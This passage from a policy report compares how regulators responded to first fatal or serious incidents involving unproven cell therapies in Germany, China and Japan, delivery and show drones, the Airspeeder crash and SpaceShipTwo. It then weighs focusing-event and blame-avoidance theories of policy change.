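Those dates make it doubtful that the death alone closed the legal route. Germany had adopted the stricter licensing rule before the child died, and the clinic was operating during the transition period. Officials could not, or did not, end that period early when the injuries came to light. Poulos argues that European law should let authorities shut a private clinic after investigating a serious injury. That power would have been more useful here than a licensing rule that had not yet taken full effect.

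China's response to Wei Zexi's death was broader. Wei, a 21-year-old student with a rare cancer, died of the disease in April 2016 after paying for immune-cell therapy at a Beijing hospital he had found through the search engine Baidu. Because the therapy did not kill him, his death was not strictly a first fatal incident. It caused a scandal because the hospital had sold a dying man an unproven treatment.

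The health authorities halted commercial immune-cell therapy nationwide and allowed it only in research. *Awakening immunity against cancer*, a guide for clinicians, adds that the incident prompted the drug regulator to review its own cell therapy rules more closely, and describes this as good for the science.

Japan has kept its legal route open. Under the *Act on the Safety of Regenerative Medicine* (Japanese Law Translation, 2013), a clinic can charge for cell treatments once a government-certified committee has screened its plan and the clinic has submitted the plan to the health ministry. This entry condition is fairly weak. Adnkronos' *Deaths, Violations Occur in Patient-Paid Regenerative Care* (2026) reports that clinics often provide such care without properly checking whether it is safe or effective.

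In August 2025 a patient at a Tokyo clinic died while receiving fat-derived stem cells. The ministry issued an emergency order to suspend the treatment, the first such order it had issued over a patient's death in regenerative medicine, according to *Woman dies after unproven regenerative medicine at clinic in Japan* (2025). The clinic blamed anaphylactic shock, a sudden, severe allergic reaction, but the cause remained unclear.

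The ministry had been disciplining clinics before this death. The Japan Times (2025) reported that in March 2025 it ordered a Fukuoka clinic to improve for offering treatments without submitting plans for them. Afterwards it seems to have become stricter. It suspended treatments at another Fukuoka clinic, which had not reported that at least five patients became unwell in 2023. Fukuoka Now's *Clinic Ordered to Halt Regenerative Treatments* also mentions requests to suspend comparable procedures elsewhere, which came closer to a programme-wide pause.

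In February 2026 the ministry ordered improvements at a third clinic, in Tokyo's Ginza district, where inspectors found that five doctors not listed in the submitted plans had given patients cultured cells, according to Jiji Press's *Regenerative Medicine Clinic in Tokyo Gets Biz Improvement Order*.

A second patient died the next month at a different Ginza clinic. She was a South Korean woman in her sixties who had travelled to Japan for stem cell treatment of chronic pain. The Asia Business Daily's *Korean Woman in Her 60s Dies During Treatment* reported that the ministry again issued an emergency suspension before anyone had established the cause.

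Japan mainly responded by suspending one operator at a time, much as Arizona did with Uber. Two deaths in seven months, both with uncertain causes, do not prove that this approach failed, but they are a good reason to doubt that the problem was limited to one careless clinic.

### Why a route closes

In the Paris case, regulators could weigh the leukaemias against nine boys who had gained working immune systems. They paused many trials but abolished nothing, and they first reopened the trials with the greatest expected benefit or the lowest risk. The XCell-Center and the hospital that treated Wei had no comparable results in their defence.

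This is partly because a clinic that can already charge for a treatment has little incentive to run a trial, which costs money and may show that the treatment is useless. Without trials, officials struggle to tell good clinics from bad ones. Closing the whole route then makes more sense than looking for the worst operator, because all the clinics lack evidence.

Clinics were also less important to the economy than a car company, which probably made it easier for officials to act. Closing the XCell-Center did not threaten a large employer or a region's hopes of leading an industry. This explanation is harder to test, because the officials had strong medical reasons to act anyway.

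Patients can be a powerful lobby too, as in Italy. From 2011 the Stamina Foundation gave people with neurological disorders a cell therapy supported only by patients' own reports. Italy's medicines agency found that the foundation met none of the conditions for giving unapproved therapies to the seriously ill, and ordered it to stop. After protests by the foundation's supporters, the government decided in March 2013 to let it continue treating existing patients, and parliament's lower house provided €3 million for a public trial, according to Poulos. The European Court of Human Rights later rejected a new patient's claim for access to the therapy.

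Stamina's supporters believed the treatment worked and had few other options. Officials who close a route on safety grounds therefore need to persuade people who consider the closure dangerous. American patient groups made a similar argument against a moratorium after Gelsinger's death, though they were defending trials rather than an untested commercial service.

Closing a route in one country can also send patients to another. After the Korean woman's death, South Korean authorities could not suspend the clinic in Tokyo. They said they would inspect immediately if they found signs of unreviewed cell procedures in South Korea, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Death of Patient During Stem Cell Treatment in Japan Draws Scrutiny*.

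### China's replacement for the closed route

China reopened in stages over ten years. Companies could develop cell therapies as drugs, and *Global Panoramic analysis of clinical research in cell therapy* lists eight approved products, the first from 2021. Most are immune cells re-engineered to attack cancer, so the halt on selling unproven immune-cell therapy did not prevent companies from developing proven versions.

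Rules for treatments that hospitals develop as medical techniques, rather than as drugs, took longer. Gu, Zheng and colleagues, lawyers at Han Kun, warned that these rules had fallen behind and risked leaving a regulatory vacuum. The government first ran a pilot in a special medical zone on the island of Hainan. Han Kun describes the pilot as covering both research and clinical use.

The State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025) then created a national route, in force since 1 May 2026. It covers new techniques that act on human cells or molecules, and separates research from paid treatment:

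- Only hospitals in China's top grade may carry out the research. They need earlier laboratory and animal evidence, and approval from their own academic and ethics committees.
- The hospital must file the study with the national health ministry within five working days of that approval. The ministry can have outside experts assess it and then order changes, a suspension or an end to the research.
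- Neither the hospital nor the sponsor may charge participants. If they do, they must refund the money and can face a fine of up to five times the amount.
- After the research, the ministry decides whether the treatment is safe, effective and ethical. Qualified hospitals may charge for it only once the ministry has approved it.

The ban on charging directly addresses the problem in Wei's case. A hospital can no longer make money from an unproven treatment by calling it research, and it must produce evidence before selling it. A hospital that uses an unapproved technique commercially can lose its profits and be fined at least 500,000 yuan, or five to ten times the profits if they reach a million yuan. It also loses the right to do such research for three years.

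The ministry finished the details quickly. It published draft approval rules on 19 April 2026 and took comments for less than a week, according to Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026). The final version took effect with the regulation itself on 1 May (LexisNexis, *NHC Issues the Work Rules for the Approval of Clinical Translational Application*, 2026). The initial scope covers five fields and seventeen types of technique, according to the law firm Fangda Partners.

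The research stage still depends heavily on the hospitals. A study could begin after it is filed but before the ministry's experts have assessed it. NIH closed a similar gap in the United States after Gelsinger's death by requiring its committee to finish reviewing a trial before anyone enrolled.

The regulation also requires a hospital to suspend a study if a participant has a severe reaction, and to ask its own ethics committee whether to continue. The hospital can then resume the study and report to the ministry within five working days. If a patient has a serious reaction to an approved treatment, the ministry must reassess the technique, which cannot be used in the meantime. One patient's reaction could therefore stop an approved treatment in every hospital in China, while a reaction to an experimental treatment would stop only the study where it happened, unless the ministry intervened.

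## Rules written before anyone dies: drones and commercial spaceflight

China's cell-therapy regulation specifies in advance what must happen after a patient has a serious reaction. The US Congress took a similar approach to commercial spaceflight in 2004. It barred most rules to protect people on board, but let regulators act once a flight had killed or seriously injured someone, or had come close to doing so. Drone rules apply before any accident, because a falling drone can hit bystanders who never accepted the risk.

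### Limits on weight, energy and distance

The main US rule for commercial drones, Part 107, dates from 2016. It covers aircraft of up to 55 pounds (25 kg) and at first allowed them to fly only by day and within the pilot's sight, according to the aviation news service AIN (2026). Operators needed a waiver or exemption from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to exceed these limits. A 2021 amendment let some drones fly over people without one, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes.

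A weight limit reduces the harm a falling drone can do, and a limit on flying over people reduces the chance that it hits anyone. Keeping the drone in sight helps the pilot avoid other aircraft. Officials can use a waiver to relax one of these limits for a particular trial and attach conditions.

The 2021 amendment also limits the injury that a drone over 0.55 pounds (250 g) could cause to what a rigid object would inflict by transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) of energy. The limit rises to 25 foot-pounds (34 joules) for drones that face tighter restrictions on flying over crowds. A drone that cannot meet either limit needs an airworthiness certificate to fly over people routinely.

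A delivery drone can easily exceed these figures. Suppose one weighing 10 kg loses power 60 metres above a street. Its energy on impact is ½mv², where m is its mass in kilograms and v is its speed in metres per second. The last two speeds below are assumptions, since the actual speeds depend on the drone's shape and parachute.

| How it falls | Speed at impact | Energy (½ × 10 × v²) |
|---|---|---|
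| Freely, ignoring air resistance | 34.3 m/s | About 5,900 joules |
| Tumbling, slowed by the air | 22 m/s | About 2,400 joules |
| Under a parachute | 5 m/s | 125 joules |

The parachute cuts the speed by a factor of about four and the energy by nineteen, because energy depends on the square of speed. The remaining 125 joules is still almost four times the higher limit. The comparison is rough, since the rule concerns the injury, and a drone that crumples or strikes a glancing blow transfers only part of its energy. But this drone weighs less than half the Part 107 limit, so that limit alone would not protect someone underneath.

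### Who has died

In October 2006 a drone crashed in Kinshasa, Democratic Republic of Congo, and killed a civilian. Dewar Donnithorne-Tait of the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International, a trade group, told FlightGlobal that this appeared to be the first such death. He said that most drones at the time had military origins and that their designers had given little thought to the energy of an impact on the ground. He expected the death to strengthen efforts to agree on common safety standards.

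The Kinshasa drone was a Belgian military aircraft supporting a European Union force, so the death did not result from a government's attempt to attract a commercial industry. In 2013 a model helicopter struck and killed a 19-year-old in Brooklyn, but he was a hobbyist flying it himself, not a bystander. Agricultural drones can be large and have dangerous rotors, but they mostly work over fields, where the crew are at greatest risk. An accident there is weak evidence of how dangerous it is to deliver parcels over a suburb.

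The accidents that tested drone-friendly governments in Britain, Switzerland and the United States between 2019 and 2025 were near misses, except for one in Orlando that caused a serious injury. They therefore can't show how those governments would react if a bystander died.

### The aircraft nobody inspected

On 4 July 2019 the Australian company Alauda demonstrated the Airspeeder, a 95 kg scale model of a racing aircraft, at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. The remote pilot lost control and used the kill switch, which had no effect. The aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where flights wait to land at Gatwick Airport, and fell when its battery ran out. It landed in a field about 40 metres from occupied houses and 700 metres outside its designated area.

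The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) had granted Alauda an exemption from the usual flying rules after reading its safety case and asking for some changes. But officials never met the company or inspected the aircraft, according to *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2025), a record by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) of its recommendations and the replies it received. The investigators found that the aircraft was poorly built and met no recognisable standard. Several statements in the safety case were untrue.

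The safety case listed 16 potentially catastrophic hazards and gave a safeguard for each, which supposedly reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The safeguards depended on the aircraft's systems working, but the CAA's guidance did not require anyone to evaluate those systems in detail. The only safety system on board was a kill switch that needed a radio signal, and the investigators thought it had probably lost that signal.

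The CAA's oversight relied on previous experience of an operator or its aircraft, and it had no experience of Alauda or its aircraft. In Arizona, Uber had not needed to submit a safety plan. Britain had an entry condition, but its officials had only Alauda's own account as evidence. An inspection would have given them a chance to notice the poor workmanship.

In February 2021 the AAIB made 15 recommendations. The CAA's replies over the next two years changed its guidance more than its requirements.

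| What the AAIB recommended | What the CAA did | AAIB's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate in detail any onboard system that guards against a serious hazard | Revised its method of assessing risk and planned a fuller one | Adequate |
| Review radio surveys from operators whose safety systems need a radio link | Advised operators to keep records | Not adequate |
| Set a minimum standard for safety systems | Set none, but improved its guidance | Adequate |
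| Require data recorders | Advised operators to consider them | Partially adequate |
| Make sure operators have an effective safety management system before authorising flights | Asked for parts of one, depending on how complex the operation was | Partially adequate |

The CAA argued that requiring a full safety management system from every operator would be neither practicable nor proportionate, because drone operations vary so much. This is reasonable for someone filming a roof with a small camera drone, but much less so for a company flying a 95 kg aircraft near houses. The CAA partly accepted the distinction, agreeing that larger, custom-built aircraft should record more data. It also hired an inspector with an airworthiness background, and in December 2021 it told the AAIB it was unlikely to accept another safety system that needed a radio signal to trigger it.

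Alauda stopped using the Mk II immediately. An Australian inspector attended a full flight test of its next model in April 2021, a kind of check the British officials had left out.

### Pauses by operators in Switzerland and the United States

Switzerland allowed Swiss Post and the American company Matternet to fly medical samples over its cities. In January 2019 one of their drones came down by parachute in Lake Zurich. In May another crashed in a wood in Zurich, close to a group of young children, after the line to its parachute broke. Nobody was hurt. The second crash was more worrying because the parachute was the last safeguard, and in the example above it reduces the impact energy from about 2,400 joules to 125.

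Swiss Post suspended the flights itself and later resumed them. Like Waymo's freeway pauses outside California, this was the operator's own decision.

In December 2024, drones in a holiday light show in Orlando, Florida, collided and fell. One hit a seven-year-old boy in the chest, and he needed heart surgery. The injury was grave even though show drones are much lighter than delivery drones. The FAA investigated, and other companies continued their shows elsewhere.

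In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, one shortly after the other. Amazon paused its flights in the area and resumed them within days, while federal agencies investigated. Because the drones share software, the repeated collision is a reason to worry about the whole fleet, as with Waymo's repeated errors in California.

### The US rule on flying beyond sight

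The United States continued to move toward wider drone use despite this. Under Part 107, most commercial drones still need an individual waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. In August 2025, eight months after the Orlando injury, the FAA proposed a new rule, Part 108, to make such flights routine. A year later it expanded BEYOND, its programme for developing these operations, by up to eight participants, according to AirPro News' *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 to Expand Drone Integration* (2026).

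The final version of Part 108 is late. Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue it, but the next morning the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA had already missed President Trump's deadline of 1 February 2026, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026).

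DroneXL attributes the delay to a dispute over right of way, not to an accident. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would sometimes have to give way to a drone. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports, and encounters in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas (Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. In January the FAA reopened public comment on the question.

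The pilots have a strong case, because someone flying a small plane may be unable to see a drone in time to avoid it, and an equipment requirement would shift some of the cost of drone delivery onto people who do not benefit from it. Drone companies want the rule soon because they have planned their businesses around it, and their trade association wants a clear way for companies with waivers to move to the new system.

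The new rule could also cover much heavier aircraft, up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) according to AirData, a company that sells drone software. That is 24 times the limit in Part 107. An aircraft of that weight hitting the ground at the 22 metres per second assumed earlier would have an impact energy of about 145,000 joules. Permission for such flights will have to depend far more on the aircraft's reliability and where it flies than on how hard it hits the ground. The limits may have changed, because the final text was not public when *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reported its submission.

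### Are the drone rules too strict?

Some critics think the FAA has been far too cautious. Calandrillo, Oh and Webb argue in *Deadly Drones* (2020) that requiring operators to keep drones in sight has pushed testing and investment abroad and blocked uses such as delivering blood and finding missing people. They say safety rules "can silently cost lives" by delaying a useful technology. Norman made the same kind of argument for self-driving cars in Arizona.

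Geofencing, software that stops a drone from entering forbidden airspace, would probably prevent many careless flights near airports. But it works only if the drone has an accurate position and responds to its controls, and the Airspeeder drone left its permitted area because its pilot had lost control of it. A minimum distance from houses that allows for loss of control would still protect people if geofencing failed.

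A low death toll may mean that drones are not very dangerous, or that the rules have kept dangerous flights away from people. Evidence from places with looser rules would help show which only if drones there flew as often and over as many people, and if officials recorded accidents equally well. The delays to delivery and rescue work matter, but they don't show that the limits were unnecessary.

### A ban on rules, with an exception for accidents

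In the United States, the FAA can regulate commercial space launches to protect people on the ground. For people on board, Congress imposed what it calls a learning period in 2004, during which the FAA may not propose most safety rules. According to SpaceNews, the period was meant to let companies start flying without the burden of regulation and build up safe practices that the FAA might later turn into rules.

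In the meantime, the law relies on informed consent. A company must tell passengers in writing about the risks and its vehicle's safety record, and warn them that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Passengers must then consent in writing. A pedestrian under a drone doesn't have that choice, which is a good reason for stricter rules on drones. But passengers' consent is less reassuring when even experts have little experience with the vehicle.

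The exception for accidents is in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*. The FAA may restrict or prohibit a design feature or operating practice in either of two cases:

- It has caused a serious or fatal injury to someone on board during a licensed or permitted commercial human spaceflight.
- It has contributed to an unplanned event on such a flight that posed a high risk of an injury like that.

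In the second case, a near miss is enough to justify a rule. In either case, the FAA must describe the incident, and the rule can apply only to launches that carry people for payment.

### How SpaceShipTwo broke apart

The exception first mattered on 31 October 2014, when SpaceShipTwo broke apart over the California desert during a test flight. The crash killed the co-pilot, Michael Alsbury, and seriously injured the pilot, Peter Siebold. Scaled Composites was developing the rocket plane for Virgin Galactic, which planned to sell trips to the edge of space.

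SpaceShipTwo had a "feather", a pair of tail booms that swung up by 60 degrees to slow and steady the vehicle on its way down. Locks held the booms in place on the way up. The crew had to unlock the booms before the vehicle went too fast, so they could abandon the climb safely if the locks jammed. Unlocking too early was also dangerous, because the forces near the speed of sound could push the booms up while the rocket was firing.

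Alsbury was supposed to unlock at 1.4 times the speed of sound, but he did so just after 0.8, and the vehicle broke up within seconds. The NTSB's *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight, Scaled Composites SpaceShipTwo* found that the probable cause was the company's failure to consider that a single human error could destroy the vehicle. Time pressure, vibration and forces that Alsbury had not felt recently made the mistake more likely. He had last flown the vehicle under power 18 months earlier.

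The FAA had missed a chance to catch this. Its permit rules required Scaled to identify human errors that could cause hazards, but Scaled's analysis did not. In 2013 the agency waived the requirement, although Scaled had not asked for a waiver, according to The Space Review's *A failure of foresight and oversight*. The FAA reasoned that pilot training, gradual testing, chase planes and the remote location made up for the omission.

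Managers at the FAA's space office also deleted technical questions staff had drafted for Scaled when the questions did not concern public safety. Some in the industry had complained about the burden. Investigators heard of "political pressure" to issue permits. The NTSB's chairman said this meant pressure to meet deadlines and uncertainty about where the agency's responsibility for safety ended.

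Nobody on the ground was hurt, so the FAA had been right about the remote location if judged only by its duty to the public. But a couple of pieces landed about 50 kilometres away, one near a high school, so the lack of injuries may have been partly luck.

### What Congress did next

The learning period was due to end eleven months after the crash, but Congress extended it, as it had done once before and has kept doing since. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code list the dates.

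| When Congress acted | New end of the learning period |
|---|---|
| February 2012 | 1 October 2015 |
| September 2015 | 1 April 2016 |
| November 2015 | 1 October 2023 |
| September 2023 to May 2024, in four short steps | 1 January 2025 |
| December 2024 | 1 January 2028 |

The November 2015 extension was a compromise. The House bill would have kept the bar until the end of 2025. An opponent quoted in Vote Smart's *Spurring Private Aerospace Competitiveness and Entrepreneurship Act of 2015* called this a "decade-long moratorium". The Senate bill would have ended the bar in 2020, according to *House Passes Six Month Extension of "Learning Period" for Commercial Human Spaceflight*. The House Science Committee stressed in a summary that the final Act kept the FAA's power to regulate after an accident.

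By May 2025, only the SpaceShipTwo accident had met the conditions for using that power, and the FAA issued no new rules in response, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). The NTSB did not recommend any either. Its ten recommendations, eight of them to the FAA, were mostly about how the agency reviews permits, communicates with applicants and inspects their operations.

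The record since then is reassuring but short. By May 2025, US companies had flown 51 commercial missions with people on board, and no passenger or government astronaut had died. The loss of SpaceShipTwo was the only catastrophic failure in 36 suborbital launches, a rate of 2.8%. By comparison, US airlines had fewer than 0.15 accidents per 100,000 scheduled flights in 2023. With so few spaceflights, another accident or accident-free year would noticeably change the rate.

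By 2023 the FAA thought that it and the industry were ready for safety rules. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, assessed the question at Congress's request and recommended letting the learning period end. It found no sign that the period had helped the industry develop voluntary standards, one of the main reasons for having it.

Companies disagreed. A SpaceX executive warned that early rules could freeze designs before they became safer, and the industry's advisory committee thought it might be decades before flights were routine enough to regulate. The first concern is serious, because a rule that specifies today's equipment could block better equipment. The FAA addresses it by setting the safety performance a vehicle must achieve and leaving the design to the company. The second argument could delay regulation indefinitely, since a small industry can always ask for more time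 to learn.

The bar still runs until 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026), updated in November. In 2025 an FAA committee set up to gather industry advice saw no "urgent need" for a new safety framework. Even if Congress lets the bar expire, the FAA cannot propose general rules before that date, so passengers will probably fly without them for some time afterwards.

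### Did naming the trigger make action likelier?

After the fatal SpaceShipTwo crash, the law allowed the FAA to act but did not require it to decide anything. It also did not stop the operator, set conditions for resuming flights or give the agency a deadline. China's cell-therapy regulation is firmer because it requires officials to act after a serious reaction to an approved treatment. This difference between allowing and requiring action also matters for stopping triggers in AI agreements.

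The trigger was also too narrow for the problem. A ban on unlocking the feather early would have applied to one unusual design. The broader failure was that a company had not considered human error, which is hard to correct by prohibiting a design feature or practice. The FAA already had a permit rule on human error and had waived it. As with gene therapy at Penn, better enforcement of an existing rule might have done more than a new one.

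The exception may even have made the learning period easier to extend. Supporters could answer safety concerns by pointing out that the FAA could still act after an accident. The committee made this point next to the extension in its summary, though that does not prove the argument changed any votes.

SpaceShipTwo is only one case, and the man who died was a professional test pilot. The deaths of paying passengers might attract more sympathy, and the Congressional Research Service expects that a high-profile accident could pressure Congress and the FAA to write rules quickly. There is a precedent in ordinary aviation. In 1996, after a prominent airline accident, Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote the airlines but kept its duty to regulate them. The FAA still has a duty to both promote and regulate commercial spaceflight.

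## What decides which response follows

The severity of the harm does not determine how a government responds. Congress extended its bar on spaceflight safety rules after a test pilot died, while China halted a whole branch of commercial medicine after a student died of the cancer he already had. Researchers who study policy after disasters point to other causes, such as the attention an event attracts, the solutions officials already have, and officials' fear of blame. Fear of losing an industry may also matter.

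### The cases side by side

The table describes the rules in force three years after each incident, whether or not the incident led to them.

| Incident | Who was harmed | Who could order a stop | First official response | Three years on | Information withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn gene therapy, US, 1999 | Volunteer died | FDA | Halted one trial, then similar ones | More monitoring, and review before treatment | Side effects and monkey deaths, the FDA alleged |
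| X-SCID gene therapy, France, 2002 | Two child patients developed leukaemia; one later died | National regulators | Suspended the trial; other countries paused similar ones | Some trials open, others suspended | None; the team reported quickly |
| XCell-Center, Germany, 2010 | Paying patient died | Unclear during a transition period | No immediate closure | Clinic closed, licences required | None reported |
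| SpaceShipTwo, US, 2014 | Crew member died | FAA | No new rule | Bar on most rules extended to 2023 | None reported |
| Immune-cell therapy, China, 2016 | Paying patient died of his cancer | National health authorities | Halted commercial treatment nationwide | National commercial route still closed | Hospital sold an unproven treatment |
| Tesla Autopilot, Florida, 2016 | Driver died | Federal regulator; no state permit to withdraw | No change by the state | State law loosened | None reported |
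| Uber, Arizona, 2018 | Bystander died | Governor | Suspended one company | Open rules kept and codified | Some earlier failures |
| Airspeeder drone, Britain, 2019 | Nobody | CAA | Investigation | Revised guidance, few new requirements | Untrue statements in the safety case |
| Cruise, California, 2023 | Bystander injured | DMV | Suspended one company's driverless permits | Safety cases required, heavy trucks admitted | The dragging |
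| Drone light show, Florida, 2024 | Spectator injured | FAA | Investigation | Too early | None reported |
| Xiaomi, China, 2025 | Three people in the car died | National ministry | Made new demands on all carmakers | Too early | None reported |
| Elevidys, US, 2025 | Two patients and a trial volunteer died | FDA for trials; it asked the company to stop sales | Held trials, requested a halt to shipments | Too early | Third death emerged in the press |
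| Stem cells, Japan, 2025 | Paying patient died | Health ministry | Suspended one clinic's treatment | Too early | None reported |
| Waymo, California, 2026 | Nobody | DMV | Barred one company from freeways | Too early | None reported |

Who was harmed explains surprisingly little about which response follows. Arizona kept its rules after a bystander's death, which might have been expected to bring the strictest response because a bystander has not accepted any risk. The two broadest first responses, both in China, followed the deaths of customers.

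The first response depended largely on what officials could stop and what they already knew. The FDA could identify similar gene therapy trials from its files, whereas Arizona had no such files and acted only against the company in the news.

Withholding information mostly affected how severely officials punished the organisation. Cruise and Penn were both punished for false or missing reports. Uber's case is less clear. Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, reported that the company had sometimes been misleading about its programme and its failures, but after the crash it gave the NTSB comprehensive data on the car's last trip. In Britain, investigators found untrue statements in Alauda's safety case, but the regulator preferred new guidance to new requirements.

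Nine of the incidents happened at least three years ago. Three years after the incidents in Arizona, Florida and US spaceflight, lawmakers had loosened the rules or extended rules that were already light. In all four medical cases, the treatment was by that point harder to offer than before the incident. California and Britain fall between these two groups.

### Attention and ready-made solutions

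The political scientist Thomas Birkland wrote the most widely used definition of a "focusing event", which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes. Such an event is sudden, relatively rare, and either harmful or a sign of possible harm. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get.

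The mechanism is publicity. A small circle of officials and companies normally handles a technical subject and tends to favour existing policy. A disaster brings in journalists, legislators and campaigners, most of whom are critical. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that interest groups then often try to widen or contain the issue, and that their behaviour depends on the event and on who belongs to the policy community.

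The Exxon Valdez oil spill, the classic case of an incident leading to reform, ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also attract enormous attention but seldom change the law, partly because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem.

Birkland (2019) argues in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that an event may break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but is not guaranteed to change policy at all. This fits several of the cases. Germany had adopted its licensing rule before the child died at the XCell-Center, and the NIH committee had objected to confidential safety reports two weeks before Jesse Gelsinger's death. Arizona was already moving towards lighter rules and continued to do so.

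DeLeo and colleagues also report evidence that single events tend not to produce change but repeated experience does, including experience in neighbouring jurisdictions. Pennsylvania wrote its testing guidance after a death in Arizona. The FDA widened its holds after the second case of leukaemia, and California restricted Waymo after repeated errors. Florida is a clear exception, because it loosened its law a few months after a second Autopilot death. The Xiaomi case is another, because a single crash led the ministry to act against the whole industry.

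John Kingdon, who coined the term "focusing event" in 1984, gave a fuller account of when attention leads to action. He divided policymaking into three streams that run largely independently:

- The problem stream contains the conditions competing for officials' attention.
- The policy stream contains proposals that specialists have already worked out.
- The politics stream includes the parties in power, the demands of interest groups and the public mood.

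A policy window opens when someone can attach an available proposal to a pressing problem at a politically favourable moment. The window soon closes, so advocates of change hurry. Their opponents try to delay, because people become less alarmed over time and start to notice what the proposed solution would require them to give up.

Gene therapy in 2000 fits this account closely. Officials who wanted earlier review could adapt a procedure that NIH had used until 1997, and the death gave them a reason to. Arizona lacked both a proposal and a willing government. The governor had loosened the rules seventeen days before the crash, and the NTSB did not recommend an application process until twenty months after it. Birkland looks for an event's effects within about two years, so the recommendation came near the end of the period when it was most likely to be adopted.

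Pennsylvania fits this pattern less well, because it had no testing guidance in force when Elaine Herzberg died but published some within four months. Officials who are willing to write a rule quickly may therefore not need one ready in advance, although the task force may already have had a draft.

The larger difficulty is that both theories can be made to fit almost any outcome. One can always say that the three streams met if a rule changed, or that one was missing if it didn't. Birkland admits that both theories are "entirely retrodictive", meaning they explain events only afterwards. They become more useful if someone checks, before an incident, whether a worked-out proposal exists and whether the government has publicly committed itself against it.

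A new law is also weak evidence that a government has learned anything. DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after disasters reinforce existing arrangements without examining whether they work. In Arizona's 2021 statute, for example, legislators made the rules more permanent without adopting the safety review that investigators had proposed.

### Blame and the fear of losing an industry

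*The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit. Voters notice losses more than gains, so a politician who brought in a thousand jobs can still suffer badly from one death. Weaver lists several ways to respond, including keeping an issue off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, passing the buck, and joining the popular side.

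Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish anticipatory blame avoidance, which officials practise before anything goes wrong, from the reactive kind. They also borrow Christopher Hood's distinction between "blame makers" and "blame takers". In these terms, a politician's task after a first death is to make sure someone else is the blame taker.

Suspending one operator is quick, identifies a culprit, and leaves the original policy looking sound, which helps explain why a government would choose it. In his letter, Governor Ducey faulted Uber before investigators had established the cause of the crash. Arizona's lack of permits may also have protected its officials, because nobody in the state had approved Uber's safety plan. There is no sign that Arizona chose its system for that reason.

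Fear of blame explains Britain's decision on X-SCID less easily. The country's Gene Therapy Advisory Committee let treatment resume despite a known risk of leukaemia. Its members were appointed experts rather than politicians, which may have made the decision easier, and they could also have been blamed if untreated children had died. When patients are desperate, as in Italy's Stamina affair, a government can lose more support by closing off a treatment than by leaving it available.

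NIH's response to Gelsinger's death is also hard to explain with this theory. NIH looked for failures well beyond Penn, and in doing so published evidence that its own reporting system had not worked. An agency concerned only with avoiding blame would have had good reason to keep attention on Penn.

Competition between jurisdictions may also explain Arizona's response, because Uber could have moved its cars elsewhere. Dailymotion's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*, which relays reporting by The New York Times, cites a company document that listed a "favorable regulatory environment" as a reason for making Phoenix Uber's main testing ground. Uber had 400 employees there. The document also listed the weather, an advantage that didn't depend on Arizona's rules.

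The cases support this explanation only in part. China's national ministry was strict, as expected, since carmakers could not escape its rules by moving within the country. But Uber chose Pennsylvania for its return to the road even though the state had tightened its process after the crash, and California attracted a large robotaxi industry despite requiring permits.

Competition between jurisdictions explains spaceflight least well. American launch companies could not avoid the FAA by moving to another state, yet Congress kept extending the ban on FAA safety rules for people on board. The industry's lobbying and the FAA's duty to promote the industry seem to be better explanations. A government may protect an industry because it wants the industry to succeed, even if no company threatens to leave.

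### What larger disasters add

Governments have long regulated after accidents. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) gives nineteenth-century examples, including workplace safety laws after mining accidents and compulsory safety equipment after railway accidents. A later book, *Policy Shock*, compares how industrialised democracies responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses ranged from cosmetic measures that hid inaction to stronger incentives, more transparency, reorganised agencies and tighter standards.

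In the book's account, a crisis can change policy by revealing new evidence or by making people judge a known risk differently. The French leukaemias provided new evidence that a feared side effect could happen in patients treated this way. Wei Zexi's death did more to change how people judged a known risk. Officials did not need his case to learn that sellers of immune-cell therapy lacked proof, but it made the practice much harder to tolerate.

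Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese argue that critics and lawmakers usually turn first to regulation after a national disaster, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Breakdown in the United States*. Arizona, Florida and Congress did not follow this pattern. But one death is rarely a national disaster, unlike an oil spill that damages a whole region's economy. This difference in scale may explain why people expect a stronger reaction to a first death than these governments gave.

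### What one death can show

Officials deciding how to respond also have to judge how dangerous the technology is, and a single death, like the one in the Tempe crash, is poor evidence of that.

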